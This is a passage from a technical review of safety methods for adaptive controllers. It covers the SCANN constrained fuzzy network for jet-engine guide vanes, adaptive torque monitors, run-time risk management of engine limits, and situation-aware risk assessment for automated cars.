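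In *Who Improves the Robot?*, a review of self-improving robots, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) conclude that the guarantee does not cover abrupt changes beyond the assumed disturbance range. They add that the permitted region may have to shrink as conditions drift, and that physical experiments must pause if no safe one is left. They also show that the total probability of a violation over repeated updates is at most the sum of the probabilities for each round. A quadrotor that updated its safe set every 10 seconds would do so 360 times an hour, so keeping the hourly total below 1 per cent in this way would require a bound of about 1 in 36,000 for each round. Ten seconds of flight data cannot support a bound that small without strong assumptions.

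### Confidence in the assumptions behind a proof

The quadrotor's second monitor checks one assumption, that the disturbance lies within its range. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, in *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, propose doing this for every important assumption behind a safety proof. Their example is an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline on the sea floor and avoids obstacles, using neural networks to interpret sonar images and to steer. The proof of its safety assumes that:

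- A1: the vehicle started from a state that the proof covers
- A2: it moves as the model predicts
- A3: the measured distance to an obstacle is nearly correct
- A4: the measured distance and direction of the pipeline are nearly correct
- A5: the detector misses no obstacles
- A6: the detector reports no obstacles that are not there

A strong current could violate A2, and murky water could violate A3 to A6. Each assumption gets a monitor that estimates the probability that it holds. Engineers then work out, in a process like hazard analysis, which assumptions matter in which situation. If the detector reports an obstacle, A5 is irrelevant, because the detector has not missed it. If it reports none, A3 and A6 are irrelevant. (The formula that Ruchkin and colleagues print has A5 and A6 the wrong way round, but their explanation is clear.)

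Leaving out irrelevant assumptions avoids needless alarms. If each of the six assumptions independently has a 95 per cent chance of holding, there is a 74 per cent chance that they all hold. When no obstacle is reported, only A1, A2, A4 and A5 matter, and the chance that all four hold is 81 per cent.

The four assumptions are probably not independent, since one cloud of silt can spoil several measurements at once. Without knowing how they are related, an engineer can say only that the chance of all four holding is between 80 and 95 per cent. Ruchkin and colleagues planned to estimate these relationships from training data and simulations. Their position paper includes no results from the vehicle and leaves open what the vehicle should do when confidence drops. Low confidence does not mean that an accident is near, because a vehicle can often avoid one even when an assumption fails, and surfacing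 at every doubtful sonar image would leave the pipeline uninspected.

### A car monitor that learns its own limits

The British carmaker Jaguar Land Rover developed a monitor that updates its definition of normal behaviour as it runs. The monitor is meant to detect when an engine delivers much more torque, or turning force, than the driver expects from the position of the accelerator pedal. A conventional monitor calculates the expected torque independently and limits the engine if the actual torque differs too much. To be accurate, it must reproduce much of the main controller, including its sport and economy modes, and engineers must revise it whenever the controller changes.

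Darnell, Birch and Sabbella's (2019) patent, *Verification module for verifying accuracy of a controller*, describes a simpler monitor that bases its expected torque only on the pedal. About every 0.2 seconds, it compares the expected torque with the controller's demand, and it calculates the average difference. About every 5 seconds, it adjusts the expected torque to reduce that difference. The patent suggests this would also work with a controller that adapts, for example to hills or different road surfaces.

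The monitor could learn a fault as normal behaviour, so Darnell and colleagues limit both the size of the shift, for example to 20 newton-metres (Nm), and its speed, for example to 10 Nm per second. If the controller gradually learns to demand 40 Nm more for the same pedal position, a fixed monitor that intervenes at a difference of 30 Nm would limit a healthy engine. An adaptive monitor with the same threshold would shift by 20 Nm, leaving a difference of 20 Nm, and would not intervene. But it would shift just as far for a fault that develops as gradually, so the engine could deliver almost 50 Nm more than originally expected before the monitor acted.

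According to the patent, the limits on learning must be large enough to allow every legitimate change in the controller, yet small enough that a real fault does no harm. If legitimate changes can be large, there may be no value that satisfies both requirements.

*Development of an Adaptive Safety Monitoring Function* (McGeoch, Botes and colleagues, 2015) lets the monitor adapt only as fast as drivers get used to a change in how the pedal responds. This ties the limit to the hazard, because a driver can control extra torque that he or she expects. However, the safety argument then depends on how quickly people adapt, which varies. A second driver who borrows the car has not adapted at all, so the monitor would have to discard what it had learned unless the remaining difference was shown to be harmless.

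Published tests of the idea used simulation. In *Development and Optimisation of an Adaptive Safety Monitor*, Akehurst, Hillis and Botes (2018) found that a two-stage version was less prone to false alarms, and hoped to transfer it between different engines and motors with little recalibration. In *Novel Functional Safety Monitoring Software in Hybrid and Electric Vehicles*, Botes reports that on a simulated electric car, the adaptive monitor with a simple torque model detected faulty demands and avoided false alarms, which had previously required a much more detailed model. Simulated software faults can test whether the monitor detects an error in time, but trials with people are needed to test whether a driver would notice and cope with the torque the monitor has learned to accept.

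## Building limits into a neural network for jet engine control

Designers can also put limits inside the learning controller, so that it rejects any change to its own rules that would break those limits. Kurd, Kelly and Austin developed a neural network of this kind at the University of York between 2003 and 2007. Kurd and Kelly tried it on a simulated jet engine, where it controlled the angle of the vanes that direct air into a compressor.

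### How a jet engine surges

A jet engine compresses air, burns fuel in it, and lets the hot gas expand through turbines and out of the back. The turbines drive the compressors. A twin-spool engine has two sets of compressors and turbines, one at low pressure and one at high pressure, on separate shafts that turn at different speeds. The pilot's lever sets a target speed, as a percentage, for the high-pressure shaft, and a controller adjusts the fuel flow to reach it. More fuel gives more thrust but heats the turbine blades, which erode if they get too hot.

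Compressor blades work like small wings, and the air must meet them within a narrow range of angles. Outside that range, the flow breaks away from the blades, which is called a stall. In a surge, violent pressure pulses run through the whole engine and can make it lose thrust or destroy it. Inlet guide vanes are adjustable blades that turn the incoming air so it meets the compressor at a suitable angle as the shaft speed changes.

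At each shaft speed there is a point at which the compressor surges, and joining these points on a graph gives the surge line. Engineers draw a working line at a safe distance from it and keep the engine on the safe side of the working line. The surge margin measures how far the engine is from surge. One common definition compares pressure ratios at the same airflow:

surge margin = (ratio at surge / present ratio − 1) × 100 per cent

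If a compressor is raising the air pressure 9.5 times and would surge at 10 times, its margin is 5.3 per cent.

The York work used a model of the Rolls-Royce Spey, which has civil and military uses. Chipperfield, Bica and Fleming (2002) had studied the same engine in *Fuzzy Scheduling Control of a Gas Turbine Aero-Engine*. Their simulation calculates the surge margin from the model's internal quantities. No sensor on the engine measures it directly, so the controller has to maintain it using measurements such as shaft speed and airflow in the bypass duct. A run-time monitor would also have to rely on indirect measurements.

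The Spey's conventional controller sets the vanes from a fixed schedule. They stay at 32 degrees below 78 per cent shaft speed and at 10 degrees above 91 per cent, and the angle falls linearly between those speeds. Chipperfield and colleagues point out that a straight line may not be the best schedule, and used a genetic algorithm to search for better ones before the engine ran. Kurd and Kelly wanted a schedule that could also keep learning in service, for example as the engine wore.

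### Four criteria for a safe network

Neural networks had controlled simulated engines before. Nabney and Cressy (1996), in *Neural network control of a gas turbine*, used several controllers to govern thrust and keep other variables in safe regions. But in safety-critical work, networks were mostly confined to giving advice, because nobody had a convincing argument that they were safe. In 2003 Kurd and Kelly proposed four criteria that such an argument would have to meet:

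1. The network maps inputs to outputs correctly. It may cover only part of the desired function, provided that engineers have found and dealt with the hazards in that part.
2. Its behaviour stays predictable and repeatable while it learns. For example, learning a better vane angle for high speed must not spoil a safe angle it already had for low speed.
3. It tolerates faulty inputs, including training examples that misrepresent the desired function. Kurd and Kelly treat this criterion as optional, depending on the application.
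4. It produces no hazardous outputs, whatever the quality of its inputs.

The first two criteria are hard to demonstrate for an ordinary network because its behaviour is spread over all its weights. No single weight corresponds to "the vane angle at low speed", and adjusting a weight to correct one response can alter many others. Designers could satisfy the second criterion by forbidding learning in service, but then the network could not adapt to wear.

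### A network made of readable rules

*Using fuzzy self-organising maps for safety critical systems* (Kurd and Kelly, 2007) defines the York solution, the Safety Critical Artificial Neural Network (SCANN), as a constrained version of an existing network, the fuzzy self-organising map. A self-organising map is a network whose neurons come to represent groups of similar inputs. In the fuzzy version, the neurons and connections encode rules such as "if shaft speed is low, set the vanes to 32 degrees".

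As in the fuzzy method for combining the F-15's monitors, these groups overlap. Suppose a shaft speed of 81 per cent counts as "medium" to degree 0.6 and "high" to degree 0.2. If the medium rule gives 24 degrees and the high rule 18, the usual method takes a weighted average:

(0.6 × 24 + 0.2 × 18) / (0.6 + 0.2) = 22.5 degrees

Each rule's output can also be a straight line, y = a₀ + a₁x, where x is the shaft speed. Learning changes a₀, a₁ and the edges of the speed range the rule covers. Because these numbers have plain meanings, an engineer can extract the rules from the network, analyse them, and put them back with limits.

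The weighted average can break those limits, because a blend of two gently sloping rules can still change steeply. SCANN therefore replaces it with a transition function, which moves from one rule's output to the next where the rules overlap and must also obey the limits.

### From a guide word to a limit

*Using Safety Critical Artificial Neural Networks in Gas Turbine Aero-Engine Control* (Kurd and Kelly, 2005) derives the limits with a form of HAZOP, the guide-word method that Guiochet adapted to robots. It first applies the guide words to the vane angle as a whole. "More" means the angle is too high, which could cause a stall, a surge, overheated turbine blades or a shaft that turns too fast. The angle could be too high because of ice, wear or the controller.

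The engine model already had a guard that kept the vanes between 0 and 40 degrees. Kurd and Kelly judged this guard unacceptable for a learning controller, since the safe range depends on shaft speed. At 60 per cent speed, 32 degrees is the normal setting. At full speed the conventional schedule uses 10 degrees, but the guard would still let the network command 32.

They then apply the guide words to each rule separately. For the low-speed rule, "more" leads to an upper limit of 32 degrees and "less" to a lower limit of 25.3. Applying "more" to the rate of change leads to a requirement that the angle stay constant across that rule's range. The guide word "no" covers a missing output, which would occur if some shaft speed belonged to no rule. To prevent this, the rules must cover every valid speed, and each rule must overlap a neighbour.

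A guide word can show that a rule needs an upper limit, but the figure of 32 degrees has to come from knowledge of the engine. Kurd and Kelly say that such figures are typically available for modern engines, whose digital controllers already use them to validate commands. Their own figures are only examples. QinetiQ, the British defence company that funded the work, supplied an engine model with deliberate inaccuracies.

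Kurd and Kelly began with only two rules, one for low speed and one for very high speed, and left the middle for the network to discover. They trained it on 91 points from the conventional schedule, and it generated two more rules. At this stage they let it learn without limits, because the starting rules were themselves faulty and the network might have to pass through other unsafe versions on the way to a safe one. They repeated the hazard analysis on the new rules, found more violations and went back to training. These are the final limits, with the rate limits read as degrees per percentage point of shaft speed:

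| Rule | Range of shaft speeds | Permitted vane angle | Permitted slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 19.9–77% | 25.3–32° | Constant |
| Medium | 70–83% | 17–30° | Falling by 1–2° per point |
| High | 80–91% | 9.87–20° | Falling by 1–2° per point |
| Very high | 88–115.1% | 9.87–15° | Constant |

### What the network may still change

In service, SCANN can tune its existing rules. For each training example, the program applies the proposed change to a temporary copy of the rules and checks the copy against every limit. If the copy passes, it replaces the current rules. If it fails, the program discards the copy but keeps the example to try again later with a smaller learning step.

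Suppose the low-speed rule gives 31 degrees and a training example has a target of 36. With a learning step of 0.4, the rule would move by 0.4 × 5 = 2 degrees to 33, which exceeds the limit of 32, so the program rejects the change. Once the step has shrunk to 0.1, the same example moves the rule to 31.5 degrees, which the program accepts. Further examples could bring the rule up to 32 but never past it. SCANN rejects an excessive change before it can affect the vanes, whereas the F-15's limiter acted after the networks had produced an excessive command.

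The limits also restrict each other. The medium rule may cover up to 13 percentage points of shaft speed, and its permitted angles span 13 degrees. If it covers the full range of speeds, its slope has to be exactly 1 degree per point. At 2 degrees per point, it can cover only 6.5 points before it runs out of permitted angles, and the neighbouring rules have to widen to cover the rest.

SCANN can also generate rules, but in the engine study the program rejected any new rule that violated a limit. One of the limits forbids a rule whose range lies entirely within another rule's range. Once four rules cover every shaft speed, a fifth will usually fit only if the ranges of its neighbours have first shrunk. Kurd and Kelly mention an alternative in which a new rule inherits the limits of the existing ones, but they did not use it in the study.

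When a change is rejected, the controller stays engaged and keeps using the last set of rules that passed. Kurd and Kelly suggest logging the rejections, because a long run of them could mean that the training data are poor or that the vanes are no longer moving where the controller sends them. This log is the closest SCANN comes to detecting that its limits no longer fit, but they proposed it as advice for maintenance staff and did not test it.

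### Results on the simulated engine

Kurd and Kelly trained the network on four sets of 91 examples and ran the engine model through a hard acceleration followed by a hard deceleration. The first set came from the conventional schedule and the second from a schedule designed for more thrust. The third was arbitrary data that violated all the safety requirements. The fourth was also hazardous, and for it they made the learning unstable by setting the learning steps much too large.

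| Quantity | Requirement | Conventional | More thrust | Hazardous data | Hazardous data, unstable learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-pressure surge margin | At least 5% | 6.96% | 5.19% | 7.39% | 5.17% |
| Low-pressure surge margin | At least 5% | 10.6% | 9.5% | 10.51% | 9.48% |
| Turbine blade temperature | At most 1,713 °C | 1,558 °C | 1,559 °C | 1,544 °C | 1,559 °C |
| High-pressure shaft speed | At most 101% | 100.5% | 100.5% | 100.6% | 100.5% |
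| Low-pressure shaft speed | At most 101% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 89.29% | 91.9% |

The engine met every requirement in all four cases. With the second set, average thrust rose about 6 per cent, from 20.1 to 21.3 kilonewtons.

That extra thrust used up most of the spare surge margin. The high-pressure margin fell from 1.96 points above its requirement to 0.19 points above it. Whether this is safe depends on the requirement chosen. In 2009 Kurd and colleagues listed 6.6 per cent as the objective for both margins in normal operation, which the conventional schedule meets but the schedule with more thrust does not.

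The extra thrust is also weak evidence that learning in service is useful. Kurd and Kelly tuned the better schedule by hand and the network then learned to reproduce it, so a fixed table with the same angles would have given the same thrust. The simulated engine was in good condition throughout, so the study did not test adaptation to wear, which was the main reason for letting the controller learn.

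The two hazardous data sets are better evidence, because they show that bad examples could not push the rules past their limits even when learning was unstable. This supports the second and fourth criteria, and part of the third. But Kurd and Kelly do not report a run on the same data without the limits, so the results do not show how close the engine would otherwise have come to surging.

The study did not cover faulty sensor readings. If the shaft is turning at 95 per cent and the sensor reads 75 per cent, the low-speed rule applies and sets the vanes to at least 25.3 degrees. That angle is within the rule's limits but more than 10 degrees above the highest angle permitted at the true speed.

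### Limits inside the learner or a monitor outside

Kurd and Kelly call their constraints "more powerful and practical than safety 'monitors'", because conventional monitors make little provision for a controller that adapts. This criticism is fair for a monitor with one fixed range, like the guard from 0 to 40 degrees. But a monitor could also store the table of final limits, look up the range for the current shaft speed, and clip any network's command to it, which would keep the vanes within the same angles as the constraints do.

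SCANN adds control over the learning. An unconstrained network behind an outside monitor can keep learning an unsafe schedule, whereas SCANN's rules stay within the limits. Engineers can also inspect what SCANN has learned, which they cannot do with an ordinary network. This was still an obstacle in 2019, when *Potential Methods to Enhance Safety within Neural Network Based Systems* (Hessami and Sutherland, 2019) reported that engineers considered it impossible to prove such networks acceptably safe with the methods of the time, partly because it was difficult to show how they reach a conclusion.

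An outside monitor protects against more kinds of fault than limits on learning, which deal only with the controller. The hazard analysis lists ice and wear as causes of a wrong vane angle. If ice jams the vanes at 32 degrees during an acceleration, the engine can head for a surge even if every rule in SCANN is correct. A monitor that measured the actual vane position could detect the jam. An outside monitor could also detect a hardover caused by a processor fault, the failure that most worried the F-15 team.

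Simplex depends on its monitor, switch and backup working correctly. SCANN's learning algorithm may propose anything, but the code that checks, stores and runs the rules has to be correct. The check on the temporary copy is a sort of monitor that acts on the controller's parameters instead of its output. SCANN also limits the designer to a network made of readable rules, which could perform worse than a less restricted one. Kurd and Kelly did not compare the two.

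Output checks can miss errors wherever they are placed. Van der Meulen, Strigini and Revilla (2005), in *On the Effectiveness of Run-Time Checks*, tried simple checks, such as whether a percentage exceeded 100, on thousands of programs submitted to a programming contest. The checks helped a great deal with very unreliable programs. Among programs that failed between once in 100 and once in 10,000 uses, they reduced undetected failures by less than a factor of two on average. These were ordinary mathematical programs, so the figures do not carry over to engine controllers. In both cases, though, a wrong output is often plausible. For example, a vane angle can be within its permitted range but wrong for the engine's condition.

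There is a good case for using both built-in limits and separate protection in a jet engine. Surge margin is hard to observe, so it makes sense to design the schedule to stay away from surge. Shaft speed is easy to measure, and modern engines already have separate governors that prevent overspeed. The need for protection is likely to grow. According to *Fuzzy controller structures investigation for future gas turbine aero-engines*, engines will have to run very close to their operating limits to meet European targets for 2050, which include a 75 per cent cut in carbon dioxide per passenger-kilometre.

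### Why limits set by hand do not scale

In 2005 Kurd and Kelly wrote that the only major challenge in their method was finding suitable safety requirements, and that this was no harder than for a conventional controller. By 2009 Kurd and colleagues had accepted that it is impractical for safety engineers to determine such limits for controllers with several inputs, citing Kurd's 2005 doctoral thesis.

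One reason is the number of rules, since SCANN needs one for every combination of input ranges. If each input is divided into four ranges, one input gives four rules. Each rule has to be checked against the eight failure modes in the engine study, which makes 32 checks. Three inputs, such as shaft speed, altitude and air temperature, give 4³ = 64 rules and 512 checks, and five inputs give 1,024 rules and more than 8,000 checks. The number of overlaps between neighbouring rules also grows, from three pairs with one input to 144 pairs with three.

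The questions also get harder to answer. An engineer can say from experience what vane angle suits 85 per cent shaft speed, but few could give separate upper and lower limits for that speed at medium altitude on a cold day, plus a permitted slope in each of the three directions.

The safe limits for the vanes also depend on the engine's other controllers. Fuel flow, vane angle and exhaust nozzle area all affect one another, so a limit on vane angle is safe only for certain behaviour of the other two. If the fuel and nozzle controllers also learned, engineers would have to set the limits for all three together.

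Kurd and colleagues warn that even a complete set of limits "may instantly become invalid" in unexpected conditions. Suppose sudden blade damage moves the surge line, so that at 85 per cent speed the compressor now needs a vane angle of 24 degrees. The high-speed rule permits no more than 20. SCANN would reject every training example that pointed towards the safe angle, just as it rejected the hazardous data in the simulation, because it cannot distinguish between the two. The controller could reach 24 degrees only if something changed the limit while the engine was running, which is what Kurd and colleagues went on to propose.

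## Revising a jet engine's limits through on-line risk management

In 2009 Kurd and colleagues proposed letting the control system change limits like the York network's during flight. It would estimate the risks to the aircraft, work out which mattered most at that moment, and set new limits for the engine's adaptive controllers accordingly. They published a design and some illustrations, but not a working system. Researchers have since built several parts of the design, mostly for road vehicles and ordinary software.

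### Two sets of limits for one engine

Kurd and colleagues take the example of an aircraft that needs full thrust to avoid a collision. They list one set of limits for normal flight and a looser set for the emergency:

| Quantity | Normal flight | Avoiding a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Surge margin, both compressors | 6.6% | 1% |
| Turbine blade temperature | 813 °C | 1,730 °C |

Suppose a compressor would surge at a pressure ratio of 10. The normal margin limits the ratio to 9.38, and the emergency margin raises that limit to 9.90. Running closer to surge allows the engine to accelerate faster. But if a hard turn disturbs the incoming air and lowers the surge point to 9.7, an engine running at 9.90 surges, while one running at 9.38 still has a margin of 3.4 per cent.

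Whether that risk is worth taking depends partly on how long it lasts. If running at a 1 per cent margin carried a 1 per cent chance of surge each minute, the risk would be about 0.3 per cent over a 20-second escape, but a surge would be almost certain over a ten-hour flight. Keeping to the normal limit is dangerous in the emergency because the engine might not produce enough thrust to avoid the collision. Kurd and colleagues point out that "maximise fuel flow" is a performance goal in ordinary flight and a safety goal during the escape.

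The normal temperature limit in their table is doubtful. In Kurd and Kelly's earlier simulation, the blades ran at about 1,558 °C in ordinary use, against a limit of 1,713 °C. The emergency figure is only 17 degrees higher than that older limit.

The proposal addresses conditions that are unexpected but not unknown, such as an overheated turbine blade in an engine that mechanics inspect regularly. The software may encounter combinations of conditions that nobody listed, and may store its solutions to them. It still evaluates them against hazards that people identified before the flight, so it could not rank a hazard they had missed.

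### From a sensed danger to new settings

An aircraft with worn turbine blades, for example, may suddenly have to climb to avoid another aircraft. In this case, the loop first collects information at several levels. The aircraft's systems report the collision threat and the fuel remaining. The engine's controllers, which set fuel flow, vane angle and nozzle area, report their current rules and any faults.

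The software then estimates the risk from each known hazard, meaning its probability combined with its consequences. It estimates both current and near-future risk because the engine keeps changing while the software works. Kurd and colleagues give the example of a system that computes a fix for excessive shaft speed, but by the time the fix is ready, the blades are too hot. Without prediction, the loop could keep observing and replanning without ever acting.

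Next it ranks the hazards. One method adds up the weighted shortfalls, but a large enough fuel saving could then outweigh a small increase in collision risk. Kurd and colleagues prefer lexicographic goal programming, which sorts goals into levels and satisfies the higher levels first. In the example, avoiding the collision comes before protecting the blades, and fuel economy comes last.

The result is a safety policy, which states what the engine must achieve, why, and which controllers are responsible. In the example, the policy is to maximise thrust while keeping the low-pressure surge margin above 0.5 per cent, and the vane and fuel controllers are responsible. That margin is half the figure in the table of limits, which suggests that both numbers are illustrative rather than real engineering values.

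The policy doesn't yet contain any vane angles or fuel flows, so the software finds them with a genetic algorithm of the kind Chipperfield and colleagues used to design engine schedules before flight. The algorithm tests many candidate sets of control rules, keeps the best and combines them into new ones. It has to search for all the controllers' settings together because they affect one another.

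To save time, the search starts from a stored scenario similar to the current one. Engineers prepare the first scenarios from safety analyses, and the software adds solutions that have worked in service. An existing method for small jet engines picked the closest stored controller, but the real situation may fall between two stored ones. Kurd and colleagues therefore let the search modify the stored solution.

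Each candidate is then tested on a detailed model of the engine. A function called the safety discriminator predicts the candidate's risks and rejects it if they are unacceptable under the policy. The search can stop once a candidate passes.

Switching to the new rules immediately could cause harm. If the old rules set the vanes to 20 degrees and the new ones to 24, the command would spike. Smoothing functions spread the change over time. At 2 degrees per second, the 4-degree change would take two seconds, and it has to finish while the plan is still valid.

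Each plan is valid only for a limited time. If the model predicts that the worn blades will last 90 seconds at the new temperature, the software must replace the plan before then. It must also replan if the plan's assumptions stop being true sooner, for instance because the other aircraft turns away and the normal limits are appropriate again.

### What the safety argument has to establish

Kurd and colleagues set out their safety case in Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram that divides a claim into smaller claims until evidence can support each one. The top claim is that the adaptive system sufficiently reduces the risk from known hazards in unexpected conditions. It rests on five main goals:

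1. The system correctly determines present and future risk.
2. It can find settings that reduce the risk without adding unnecessary new risks.
3. It can find them while they are still useful.
4. The controllers follow the chosen settings, and the change itself is safe.
5. The system is suitable for the conditions in which it operates.

Some requirements apply under every policy. For example, a controller must always produce an output, and that output must not jump. Engineers can establish such properties before flight with a constrained network like SCANN, so the loop only has to change the limits that depend on context.

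The first three goals depend on predictions about an engine in an unusual state. Kurd and colleagues do not accept performance tests alone as sufficient evidence for certification, but their argument depends on strong evidence that the engine model is accurate, which they do not provide. They used a Simulink model of a Rolls-Royce engine that could represent wear and actuator faults, and showed how the discriminator might accept some candidates and reject others based on their current and predicted risks. They did not report a complete run from detecting an emergency to applying new settings, or how long a search would take. They list automated policy writing and accurate modelling among the remaining work.

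### Weighing engine failure against the emergency

In *A Risk Management Architecture for Emergency Integrated Aircraft Control*, a NASA team (McGlynn, Litt and colleagues, 2011) quantified a similar trade-off for aircraft that could use their engines beyond normal limits in an emergency. Pilots have occasionally steered damaged aircraft with the throttles alone. The crew of a cargo plane landed this way in Baghdad in 2003 after a missile disabled the hydraulics. But engines take seconds to respond, and making them respond faster raises the risk of a compressor stall.

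The team treated engine failure and failure to survive the emergency as independent, and combined them as

R_total = 1 − (1 − R_engine)(1 − R_situation)

Pushing the engine harder raises the risk from the engine, R_engine, but lowers the risk from the emergency, R_situation. The flight computer gets R_engine for each performance level from the engine computer, adds its own estimate of R_situation, and requests the level with the lowest total.

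In one simulation, an aircraft had lost 45 per cent of the effective area of its vertical tail and used uneven engine thrust to damp its swaying. In another, an aircraft taking off had to climb over an obstacle on the runway. In both cases, the total risk was lowest when the engine risk was 15 per cent. This agreement means little, because the team compared only five levels, and the nearest others were 10 and 25 per cent. On the runway, the chosen level gave the aircraft a better than 95 per cent chance of clearing the obstacle if the engines did not fail. Including the chance of engine failure, the total risk was still between 15 and 19 per cent.

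The formula is simple, but its inputs are hard to obtain. For the damaged tail, McGlynn and colleagues assigned zero risk of failing to land safely to an aircraft that met a military standard for acceptable handling, and 100 per cent to one whose swaying never died down. They estimated the risks in between by drawing straight lines between these two values. For a fast sway, an aircraft with half the required damping was therefore given a 50 per cent risk, although no pilot had tested that figure. They describe their estimates as examples only and suggest measuring the actual risks by having pilots attempt landings in a simulator.

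The risk also varies from engine to engine. *Incorporating Risk into Control Design for Emergency Operation of Turbo-Fan Engines* (Weiss, Kolmanovsky and Merrill, 2011) proposes relaxing the limits according to each engine's monitored condition. The limits would then be relaxed less for a worn engine than for a new one.

### How a revised limit could cause an accident

This kind of loop relies most on the engine model near surge, where the model is hardest to check. If the model overstates the surge margin by 2 percentage points, an engine held at a calculated 6.6 per cent has a true margin of 4.6 per cent, and one held at a calculated 1 per cent has already surged. Kurd and colleagues suggest using machine learning to keep the model matched to the engine. But the engine normally runs well away from surge, so little of its data would cover the emergency, and no sensor measures the margin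 directly.

*Gas turbine aero-engines real time on-board modelling*, by Wei, Zhang and colleagues, describes extensive use of on-board engine models to improve performance and reliability. That experience makes the loop more feasible, but a model that is accurate in everyday use may not be accurate at a 1 per cent margin.

The time needed for the search is another difficulty. If the genetic algorithm keeps 50 candidates, improves them over 40 rounds and tests each at five shaft speeds, it must run 10,000 simulations, which take ten seconds at a millisecond each. A good stored scenario might reduce the search to five rounds and 1.25 seconds, but an emergency unlike any stored one would need the longer search, and a ready-made answer is also least likely to work in that case.

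The software can also be wrong about the context. Suppose a runway sensor reports an obstacle. If the obstacle is real, a normal takeoff carries a 60 per cent risk, and extra thrust cuts the total to 19 per cent. If it isn't, a normal takeoff carries almost no risk, while extra thrust still carries the 15 per cent risk of engine failure. Extra thrust therefore lowers the average risk only if the obstacle has at least a 27 per cent chance of being real. Obstacles on runways are so rare that even a good sensor could produce more false reports than true ones.

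When reducing one serious risk increases another, a strict ranking may give the wrong answer. For example, full thrust might leave a 5 per cent risk of collision but have a 30 per cent chance of breaking a worn blade before the aircraft is clear. Moderate thrust might leave a 12 per cent risk of collision and a 4 per cent chance of breaking the blade. A controller that puts collision first would choose full thrust. If the aircraft cannot survive without the engine, McGlynn and colleagues' formula gives a total risk of 34 per cent for full thrust and 16 per cent for moderate thrust. The ranking would work only if the estimate of collision risk already included the effect of losing the engine.

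The most troubling problem is that the loop can loosen its own limits. A limit protects the engine when the controller misjudges the situation, but if the same misjudgement can also loosen the limit, that protection disappears when it is needed. A fixed outer limit that the software cannot change would contain the damage. However, it would have to be set at 1 per cent or lower to permit the collision manoeuvre, so it could not guarantee the normal 6.6 per cent at other times.

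Designers could reduce this danger by letting the software tighten limits by itself, but loosen them only for a short time and after a second, independent system had confirmed the emergency. McGlynn and colleagues would leave much of the control with the pilot, and allow automatic changes where a small engine risk brings a large improvement in handling. A pilot's approval is a good safeguard when there is a minute to decide, as there may be with a damaged tail, but a poor one seconds before a collision.

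### Rechecking requirements while software runs

Radu Calinescu and Marta Kwiatkowska, who helped write the engine proposal, were already working on automatic checks of this kind for computer systems. *Using Quantitative Analysis to Implement Autonomic IT Systems* (Calinescu and Kwiatkowska, 2009) describes software that adapts by repeatedly analysing a model of itself. The model is a Markov chain, a set of states with a probability for each move between them.

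Calinescu, Ghezzi and colleagues (2012), in *Self-Adaptive Software Needs Quantitative Verification at Runtime*, explain the method with a medical assistance system that analyses patients' data and sends an alarm if necessary. One requirement is that no more than 0.5 per cent of analyses may lead to a failed alarm. If y is the failure rate of the analysis service, x is that of the alarm service, and 12 per cent of analyses call for an alarm, the probability is

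P = (1 − y) × 0.12 × x

With y at 0.0015 and x at 0.04, P is 0.48 per cent and the system meets its requirement. If monitoring shows that x has risen to 0.045, P becomes 0.54 per cent. The software then looks for another alarm service and checks the new combination before using it. It can sometimes act before any alarm triggered by an analysis has failed, because failures of patient-requested alarms also raise the estimate of x.

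Engineers can work out the formula, which is the slow part, before the system goes into service, so the software then only has to insert new values. For models that don't reduce to a convenient formula, a second technique rechecks only the parts affected by a change, and has cut checking time by up to a factor of 100. These methods address the time problem in the engine proposal, but only for models with a manageable number of states. Calinescu and colleagues tried run-time verification on power management, data centres and networks of online services. An engine is much harder to reduce to such a model because its temperatures, pressures and speeds vary continuously.

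They also describe the result as "irrefutable proof" that the new configuration meets its requirements. The proof applies to the model and depends on the estimated failure rates. Four failures in 100 alarms suggest a rate of 4 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 10 per cent. The system no longer meets the requirement once the rate reaches about 4.2 per cent, so these data could not show whether it does.

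### Estimating risk from the traffic situation

Most recent work on estimating risk during operation concerns road vehicles. Carmakers usually design automated vehicles for the worst case, which makes them slow and hesitant in ordinary traffic. *SINADRA* (2020) proposes monitors that assess the current situation instead, much as a human driver does. The monitors use Bayesian networks, which represent how one uncertain fact changes the probability of another.

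For example, suppose the car ahead has a 1 per cent chance of braking hard in the next few seconds on an open road, and a 20 per cent chance if a pedestrian is waiting at a crossing. If the camera gives an 80 per cent probability that there is a pedestrian, the chance of hard braking is

0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 1% = 16.2%

The vehicle can increase its distance before the car ahead has slowed, whereas a monitor that used only speeds and distances would have to wait until it slowed.

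Reich, Wellstein and colleagues (2021) turned the method into open-source software in *Towards a Software Component to Perform Situation-Aware Dynamic Risk Assessment*. The software classifies the situation, predicts what other drivers intend to do, generates their possible paths and calculates the risk. They demonstrated it in the CARLA driving simulator, in a scenario where the vehicle ahead brakes.

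Simple averaging can mislead when sensor data are poor. If fog reduces the camera's 80 per cent to 50, the estimated chance of braking drops to 10.5 per cent, so poorer sensing makes the road appear safer. Schneider, Reich and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* that such uncertainty should make the risk estimate more conservative and increase the safety margins.

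Schneider and colleagues place SINADRA in a loop similar to the engine's. The vehicle assesses both external risk and its own abilities, such as the state of its brakes and sensors, and then adjusts limits that designers would otherwise have fixed. One candidate is the safe distance in a rule-based driving system, which human drivers often violate without harm. But they keep a simple, conventionally verified layer underneath to ensure safety. Ideally, the outer layers work well enough that this layer rarely has to act.

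This arrangement suits a car better than it suits an engine in a collision emergency. A car can often drive more smoothly without coming near its last emergency-braking threshold, but the 2009 proposal gets its extra thrust by operating the engine where a cautious last layer would intervene. Schneider and colleagues also leave open which risk factors a vehicle must observe and how to combine them into a boundary between safe and unsafe.

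Computing speed is less of an obstacle for risk estimates than for a genetic search. *ReSonAte* (2021) calculates risk in 0.3 milliseconds on average, excluding the time its monitors take. It uses bow-tie diagrams, which show a hazard's possible causes on one side and its consequences on the other. Its tests also used CARLA. The paper leaves switching controllers in response to risk for future work.

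The University of York and Fraunhofer IESE, the German institute where Schneider and Reich work, both contributed to these ideas and have since collaborated on a safety architecture for autonomous vehicles. They intend to bring the results into standards.

### Safety cases that change in operation

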